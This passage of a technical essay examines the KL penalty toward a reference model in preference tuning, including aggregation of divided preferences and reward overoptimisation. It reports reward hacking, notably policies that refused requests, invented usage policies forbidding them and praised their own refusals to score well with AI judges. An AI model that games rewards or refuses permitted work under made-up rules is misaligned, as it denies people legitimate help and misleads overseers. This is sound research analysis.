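### Rewarding entropy in reinforcement learning

If an entropy reward underlies SimPO, it might also replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own samples. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, divided by response length so that the model couldn't increase the bonus by writing longer summaries.

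The bonus mostly failed as a substitute for the KL penalty. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three models trained with the bonus over-optimised the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the 1B model improved on its SFT checkpoint, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8B model never beat its SFT checkpoint, even at the lowest learning rate.

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus instead grows as the policy's own samples become less probable, so it can reward drift and does not pull the policy towards any particular behaviour. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model, which supports this explanation, but it did not do so in the 2.8B model. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once and describe their evidence as correlational.

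They suggest that SimPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed set of responses and uses a margin. When they measured the reference model's log-odds between preferred and rejected responses during DPO training, the batch averages stayed within a narrow range, so a fixed margin may be a reasonable substitute. But batch averages hide the differences between individual pairs, which contain the reference model's defaults.

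### Recipes with no penalty

Many recipes with verifiable rewards set β to zero and add nothing in its place. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight Chinese model, describes removing the KL term from reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and tool use to speed up improvement. The rewards are binary, and some come from judge models. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

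Lambert also co-wrote TMax, a June 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. TMax found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0.

The practice isn't universal. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, has a fixed β of 0.05, according to Lambert, and the institute's Tulu 3 recipe keeps a reference model in its DPO stage. GLM-5 has no DPO stage and goes from SFT to reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. For general conversation, the developers use responses by human experts as style anchors, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic. This gives the model a default to stay near that comes from human writing instead of an earlier checkpoint.

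Lambert's argument for dropping the penalty is that models are much less likely to exploit a verifiable reward than a reward model. This is a good reason if the reference only marks a safe zone, but a weaker one if the reference is a default norm. A unit test can reliably show that code works, but it doesn't check whether the accompanying explanation is honest or polite.

### Staying close to the sampler

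Training recipes without a reference model still limit how far the model moves, but they measure the distance from the model that generated the samples. In large training runs, one system generates responses and another updates the model. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the responses may come from a copy of the model that is several updates old. Lambert reports that for agents, this mismatch has become a more pressing cause of failure than drift from the starting model. In TMax, instability increased in conversations with more than 10 assistant turns and didn't occur in those with fewer than 5.

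*GLM-5* handles the mismatch by dividing each token's probability in the training system by its probability in the sampling system. If the result is below 1/2 or above 2, the token has no effect on the update. For example, a token is ignored if the sampler gave it 10% and the training system gives it 25%. The paper calls the upper limit β, but this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. A separate rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside the range of 0.8 to 1.28 times its value before the update.

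These limits restrict how far each update can move the model from a version that is at most a few updates old. They work like a reference that resets after almost every batch, so a model could reverse one of its original defaults over thousands of small steps without exceeding the limits.

Training in successive stages can weaken abilities learned in earlier ones, so GLM-5's developers use the final checkpoints of those earlier stages as teachers in the last stage. The model answers prompts from the teachers' training sets, and training pulls it toward the teacher in the same way as in Thinking Machines' repair of a damaged chat model. This serves the same purpose as a reference penalty, but it comes after the earlier stages and covers only the kinds of prompts that the developers include.

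### Why reinforcement learning stays close anyway

Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. On six benchmarks of earlier abilities, the language models trained with GRPO scored almost the same as before, while those trained with SFT scored lower, especially after training on mathematics.

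Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies were equally right. A quadratic function of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence between the original network π₀ and the new network π on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing pictures. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π₀), explained 93%, and measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 34% to 58%.

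Lambert quotes the 0.96 figure without mentioning that it comes from this small network. In the language models, R² was 0.71, still a strong relationship. Also, the forward KL is the better predictor, but the usual penalty is the reverse KL.

The advantage comes from learning on the model's own samples. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that used the model's samples, GRPO and training on its correct answers, with two that used outside answers, SFT and a version of SimPO. The first two stayed much closer to the starting model at the same accuracy. SimPO behaved like SFT even though it also learned from bad examples. On the digits, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when trained on the correct answers closest to the original network's distribution.

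A short calculation shows why a model's own samples help. Suppose the starting model π₀ answers correctly with probability p, and let π₀⁺ be its distribution over correct answers only. For any policy q that always answers correctly,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0^{+}) - \log p.$$

This is smallest when q equals π₀⁺, which we get by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers. In the moon landing example, suppose a check accepts any technical answer. The reference gave 60% to the technical answer that credits America and 30% to the one that credits humanity. Keeping only these two answers raises their probabilities to 67% and 33%, with a divergence of 0.11 nats. Training on demonstrations that always credit humanity would also pass the check every time, but with a divergence of 1.20 nats.

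Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a binary reward converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model. The penalised optimum also approaches this policy as β goes to zero, so in theory the starting model acts as a reference even when β is zero.

### The starting model as an unchosen reference

Real training doesn't follow the theorem exactly, because it takes small gradient steps rather than a series of complete moves to a reweighted distribution. In the simplest model, with one adjustable score per answer, each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. The score of the answer that credits America would initially rise twice as fast as that of the answer that credits humanity, and the odds would grow beyond 2 to 1. This fits the exaggerated preferences that Li and colleagues found in Qwen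 models trained without a penalty.

The experiments also don't show how long the model stays close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to run easily to convergence, so the strong result on the digits may not carry over to very long runs. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test methods that learn from samples by slightly older copies of the model, as many agent recipes now do. They also don't know why a large divergence on a new task damages old abilities. Their benchmarks cover abilities such as coding and general knowledge, so the results can't show whether a model kept its tone or its stance on immigration.

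The starting model is therefore a reference in a loose sense. It influences which of several equally good answers the trained model gives, and developers usually choose it for its abilities without thinking of it as a default. Unlike with a real reference, nothing pulls the model back toward it during training. How much of its behavior survives depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the source of the samples, none of which developers normally set with defaults in mind. A penalty would let a developer start from a capable SFT model and use another checkpoint as the reference, but without one the same model has to serve both purposes.

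Training without a reference model could matter for written reasoning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning that reaches the right answer receives the same reward whether or not people can follow it. Any readability then comes from the starting model, and the reward gives training no reason to preserve it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero did mix languages in its reasoning, but it was trained with a weak penalty for diverging from a reference model that was itself updated during training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. A direct test would train the same model with and without a fixed reference, match the two versions for accuracy, and ask people how well they can follow the reasoning.

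## How the reference counts when people disagree

When everyone prefers the same response, the penalty only limits how far the model moves toward it, but when people disagree, the penalty also affects whose preference the model follows. This is because the tuned model combines people's preferences with the reference's, giving the reference a weight that depends on β.

### One extra voter

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable responses. The reference gives the first a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.10, but 60% of people prefer the second. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores the second response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), its odds of the first response over the second are

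$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1 the odds are 6 to 1 in favor of the first response, so the tuned model gives it about 86% of the time, although most people prefer the other one.

| β | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

When β is large, the tuned model stays close to the reference even if most people prefer the other response, and when β is small, it almost always gives the response that most people prefer. A β of about 0.156 happens to reproduce the 60-40 split in people's preferences. But if the reference had favoured the second response by 0.90 to 0.10, the model would give that response 99% of the time with the same β, so no single β can match people's preferences on every prompt.

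Asking more people doesn't reduce the reference model's influence. The reward depends on the share of people who prefer each response, so ten raters and ten thousand raters with the same 60-40 split lead to the same tuned model. In ordinary Bayesian updating, by contrast, enough evidence eventually outweighs the prior.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, where the tuned model practically ignores a minority preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a reward model and then tuning the language model with a penalty.) They show that the standard objective is guaranteed to reproduce people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference is uniform. The bias comes from the objective, so a perfect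 reward model doesn't remove it, and neither do other common measures of divergence.

The danger is greatest when the reference is very lopsided. If it gives the first response 99 times as often as the second, and 60% of people prefer the second, the tuned model gives the second only 1.5% of the time at β = 1. To see how common such references are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference's relative probability for one of the two responses was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

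They suspect that length is partly responsible, since ten extra tokens at 1.5 nats each make a response about three million times less likely. This weakens the experiment as evidence about opinions, because a minority view can be worded in many ways, each very improbable, and still appear in a large share of answers. Lopsided odds between two texts therefore don't show that the view behind one of them has disappeared.

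Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the tuned model match people's preferences exactly. By solving a differential equation, they found that it has to be an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. This removes the reference, and the text predictably becomes much worse. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step.) The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

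Xiao and colleagues' practical version brings the reference back as a filter. Text that is likely enough under the reference gets the entropy bonus, and everything else gets the usual KL penalty. The reference then helps determine what counts as normal language but does not affect the choice between two responses that both pass. To test the method, they measured the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. For Llama at β = 1, it fell by about 30%, from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, the best setting reduced it by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. The best result for OPT was a 41% reduction.

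The improvement had side effects in the Llama run at β = 1. The average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is supposed to encourage variety. The remaining divergence was also large, so the model was still far from matching the reward model.

Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer, so a model need not repeat a misconception as often as people hold it.

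### Separating variety from agreement with the reference

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the problem to the fact that β does two jobs. The penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The KL penalty, which is weighted by β, splits into two terms. The first is the entropy of the policy and rewards variety. The second rewards responses that are likely under the reference. A developer who lowers β to reduce the reference's influence also reduces the reward for variety, so the policy shifts toward the responses the majority prefers.

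Slocum and colleagues prove this for two responses. If a share p of people prefers response y, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1, the objective raises each group's share to the tenth power. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference gives both the same probability, the tuned model gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100.

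Slocum and colleagues attribute this amplification to the KL penalty, which is only partly right. Without any penalty, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the model would always choose the answer preferred by a 51% majority. The penalty reduces the amplification, but not enough at the usual settings. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that a tuned model would nearly always pick the same one of two synonyms that people like about equally, but with a 52-48 preference this happens only when β is close to 0.01.

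Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights: α for entropy and β for agreement with the reference. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the example with a 0.90-0.10 reference and a 60% majority for the second response, this gives:

| α (variety) | β (agreement with the reference) | First response | Second response |
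|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 60% |

The first two rows are the standard objective. With α = 1 the people's shares enter unchanged, and β determines how far the reference shifts them. The change to DPO is small. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

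which is ordinary DPO when α equals β and the loss without a reference when β is zero.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B Instruct with the HH-RLHF comparisons, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to as much as 11 times that. They compared it with training with DPO and sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each token. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor started to contain strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole responses, which keeps them in the same order of probability. It gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure, and beat more refined sampling methods on six of them.

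In mathematics, variety helped only with hard problems. Given 128 attempts at each of the hardest grade-school problems, the new method did 10% better than DPO and 4% better than DPO at a higher temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO was best. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model overconfident, while with a larger α the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than it had before preference tuning.

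These experiments measure variety, problem solving and calibration, not whether each group in a population gets its share of the answers. Reproducing people's shares would take an α of 1, but the best results came from values well below that. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise as a reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, and much of that disagreement may be random error, which a model that copied the shares would reproduce. A developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether a 63-37 split is a real difference in values or a clear preference with many mistakes.

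### How GRPO combines preferences

*Logarithmic pooling* is an old statistical method for merging probability distributions. It raises each distribution to a power, its weight, and multiplies the results. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the standard objective combines the reference with the preferences in the reward model this way, giving the reference a weight of 1 and the preferences a weight of 1/β.

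Because the weights add up to more than 1, the result is more extreme than either the reference or the people when the two agree. If both favour a response by 80 to 20, a plain average would keep it at 80%. Logarithmic pooling gives it 94% at β = 1 and more than 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

GRPO combines preferences differently. From each reward it subtracts the average for the group of sampled responses, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Its penalty also behaves like forward KL once training has settled. (Vojnovic and Yun use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.) They show that a settled policy satisfies

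$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta},$$

where A(y) is the average normalised reward of y compared with the policy's other responses. Responses with equal rewards still keep the reference's odds, but the exponential is gone.

With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward gap, so only the ranking matters. The table applies their formula for large groups to a reference that gives the second response 10%, at β = 1:

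| People who prefer the second response | Its share under the standard objective | Its share under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 10% | 59% |
| 60% | 14% | 59% |
| 99% | 92% | 59% |

Under GRPO, the second response's probability jumps from 1% to 59% when two people in a hundred change their minds, but near unanimity raises it no further. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's training library, any majority, however small, would raise it to 99.9%. The penalty also weakens as the policy settles on one response, because the rewards within a group then vary less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives the remaining differences more weight.

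This analysis ignores GRPO's limits on the size of each update and assumes the reward model gives a response the same score every time. With more than two responses, the relative sizes of the reward gaps matter again. Still, GRPO seems a poor choice for questions on which people are closely divided. Vojnovic and Yun show that a developer can restore logarithmic pooling by correcting the penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation.

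### How much average benefit the limit can cost

A 60-40 split doesn't show how strongly either side feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much users can lose on average because of this. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses x and y according to their own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(s\,[u(x) - u(y)]\big).$$

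The constant s measures how reliably users choose what they like better. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) If a user picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility. Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy only with policies within the same limit on KL divergence from the reference.

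| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s, at most of order s² | at least exponential in s |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about s/2 | about s/2 |

Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data, because comparisons can split evenly when a few people care greatly about one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. But a KL limit makes RLHF much worse, and DPO has the same optimum. If the developer chooses the pairs for comparison jointly instead of drawing each response independently, RLHF's distortion may be unbounded.

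The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. Most people love c and mildly like a, while a small minority likes only b. With s = 5 and a minority of 3%, the numbers are:

| Response | Utility for the 97% | Utility for the 3% | Average utility | How often it beats c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose c appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as a or b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c, and both nearly always lose. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, because b's few supporters almost always choose it, so the reward model scores b above a. People who compare a and b directly choose a 71% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to correct the scores.

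The mistake would be harmless if the policy could move to c, which has the highest reward and utility. But suppose the reference practically never produces c and splits its probability evenly between a and b. A KL limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats, then allows the policy to put nearly all its probability on a or on b, but not to make c common. RLHF chooses b, which has an average utility of 0.03, although a would have given 0.19, higher by a factor of about 6.5. At s = 10, with a minority of 0.02% and c appearing about 22,000 times as often as the others, the factor is 500.

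In this contrived example, the reward model is most accurate on the comparisons people made most often, but the reference confines the policy to responses they rarely compared. Some mismatch of this kind is common, because many experiments with open models use UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare the reference's own outputs. Their result gives a second reason, besides the accuracy of the reward scores, to use the model that generated the compared responses as the reference.

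### Nash learning

Nash learning avoids this problem because it never reduces a response to a single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can do better by changing its strategy.

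They illustrate the difference with three equally large groups. The first group always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Overall, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with a probability of two thirds, as in rock-paper-scissors. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. If the first group shrinks to 32% and the others grow to 34%, the Nash policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. Maximising a reward with no KL penalty would always give response 1. Because the rewards are nearly equal, a KL penalty would make the policy less extreme, but it would do this by moving the policy back towards the reference model.

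The same idea explains the better bound under a KL limit. Both players must stay within the limit, so the possible rivals include the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against that rival. Gölz and colleagues then enclose the S-shaped logistic curve between two straight lines, which turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities. The ratio of the best average utility to the Nash policy's can be at most

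$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

For s = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best average utility within the limit. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning chooses a over b because a wins the direct comparison.

In practice, Nash learning usually has a KL penalty instead of a limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee then holds for any reference and any strength of penalty. However, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies no further from the reference than itself. With a very strong penalty, the policy barely moves, so the guarantee means almost nothing. The reference also still influences the result. In the opening example, the penalised Nash policy at β = 1 gives the majority's choice only 11% of the time, less than the 14% under the standard objective.

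Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current policy and a small amount of the reference, and it beat the RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. A version trained only against the fixed reference beat the reference in 94% of comparisons, but beat the RLHF model in only 15%. The researchers caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods learn from different models of preference. The experiment also used a single AI judge, so it can't show whether Nash learning serves a divided population better.

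### Several references

A developer who distrusts any single reference can use several and give each a weight. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives exact solutions for this case. If the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, penalising the weighted sum of the usual KL divergences is equivalent to using one combined reference,

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)^{w_1}\, \pi_2(y)^{w_2} \cdots.$$

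This is logarithmic pooling again, now applied to the references. With forward KL divergences, the combined reference is instead the weighted average of the references' probabilities.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of models. Suppose one reference adds a warning to half of its answers to a medical question and another does so once in 10,000 answers. If the references have equal weight and the only two possible responses are "with a warning" and "without", the plain average includes a warning 25% of the time, but logarithmic pooling includes it only 1% of the time. An earlier method called MRPO uses a harmonic mean, which would include the warning about 0.03% of the time. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) traces this harmonic mean to an approximation of the objective. A single reference can therefore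 preserve a behaviour under the plain average, but can nearly eliminate it under logarithmic pooling and even more so under the harmonic mean.

There is little evidence on how this works in practice. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models* notes that the experiments with the exact solution used only two references, so nobody knows whether the solution remains stable with more.

If references encode norms, the weights given to them determine whose norms count, and developers currently set those weights. Whether equal weights are fair depends on which models are on the list. If three of four references learned from the same demonstrations, the people who wrote those demonstrations effectively have three votes. Even with one reference, β determines how much the reference counts relative to people's preferences on every question that divides them, yet developers usually choose β for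 its benchmark results.

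## Whether staying close to the reference prevents reward hacking

The main technical argument for penalizing distance from the reference model is that a reward model's scores are reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Training the policy for a high score pushes it toward responses the reward model overrates, and staying near the reference is supposed to keep it among responses that are scored accurately.

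The argument that staying close to the reference prevents reward hacking needs two premises. The first is that the reward scores are roughly right on the reference's typical responses. The second, which is much less secure, is that a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference rarely produces responses whose scores are badly wrong.

### The gold reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, as in the later experiments on resets. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a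 proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score R with

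$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β.) They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a, so the policy could move further before its quality declined. A larger policy, by contrast, peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller one.

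So distance from the reference does predict when a reward model stops being useful. But when Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on that distance, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the gap between the two was larger. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, although they warn that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained.

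A developer using either a penalty or early stopping still needs some measure of true quality besides the proxy to find where it peaks. The two methods are also equivalent only in gold reward. The synthetic experiments on tied symbols showed that models trained with and without the penalty can reach nearly the same reward and still have different defaults.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mostly on failures outside the training data, because random noise in the reward model can't explain it. If longer answers were always better among the compared responses, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. If instead the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the true reward, only by less than the proxy suggests, so the gold score would flatten but not fall.

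### What later tests confirm and revise

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same pattern of initial improvement followed by decline. The problem also occurs in DPO, although DPO trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

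Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. A limit well below log M wastes information in the data, and one well above it invites over-optimisation. The rule is stingy, since doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

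A test of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. The test used selected or reweighted samples from the reference instead of a trained policy, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would follow the same rule.

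The most direct recent test of the penalty is by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores answers without reasoning first. The judge had learned from the scores of a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge, was similar at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The test covers only one policy and one judge, but its result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues.

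Policies trained without a penalty on judges that reason before scoring did very well with the gold judge, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. One such model beat a baseline from Google in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark with a different AI judge. A gold model therefore only approximates true quality, and experiments that rely on one can miss reward hacking that scores well with both the training judge and the gold judge.

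Preference reward models remain easy to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and the reward kept rising while results on external benchmarks eventually fell. To counter this, they had a language model read samples during training and write penalties for the unwanted behaviours it found. Unlike a KL penalty, this method targets specific behaviours, but only those the language model detects. Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation is another alternative that needs no reference model.

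### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) challenge the second premise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They write the proxy reward as the true quality of a response plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. This depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

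Suppose the reward model overrates the reference's responses by more than t points with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Overrating by 1,000 points then happens once in a billion responses. Now build a new policy in three steps:

1. Pick a threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses overrated by more than t to 10/t, keeping their relative probabilities.
3. Scale down all other responses equally.

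The overrated responses appear with probability 10/t and are overrated by 1.5t points on average, so the proxy reward rises by about 15 points whatever the threshold t, but the KL divergence shrinks as t rises. The last column repeats the calculation for *light-tailed* errors that exceed t with probability exp(−t), where the same steps raise the proxy reward by about 10 points.

| Threshold t | Overrated responses after the change | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
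|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses still come from the reference's ordinary output, so true quality has barely changed, yet the heavy-tailed proxy rises by 15 points with almost no divergence. Replacing the 10 in step 2 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large, and a high enough threshold again makes the divergence tiny. Increasing β doesn't help, because the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so the objective has no optimum.

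With light tails, a small divergence does limit the damage from reward hacking. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K) in expected reward. At 0.15 nats, that is about 0.55 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

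Requiring errors to be independent of quality is a strong condition, and weaker versions of it may not be enough. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its errors on middling responses have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. The very highest scores still go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores brings average quality back to where it started.

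To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B Chat looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens had light tails with the Pythia model, but the result for Starling was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, against a chat-model average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

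These reward models therefore don't seem to allow catastrophic Goodhart, though a stronger search might find worse errors. The construction also requires rewards that can be extremely large, so it doesn't apply to a check that returns only 0 or 1. It shows that bad policies exist within a small divergence from the reference model, but not that training will find them. If over-optimisation happens even when tails are light, it must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, so that the proxy overrates features people actively dislike. In that case, the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference tuning works as well as it does.

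### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero on the reference policy's behaviour, which is a weaker and more realistic assumption. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

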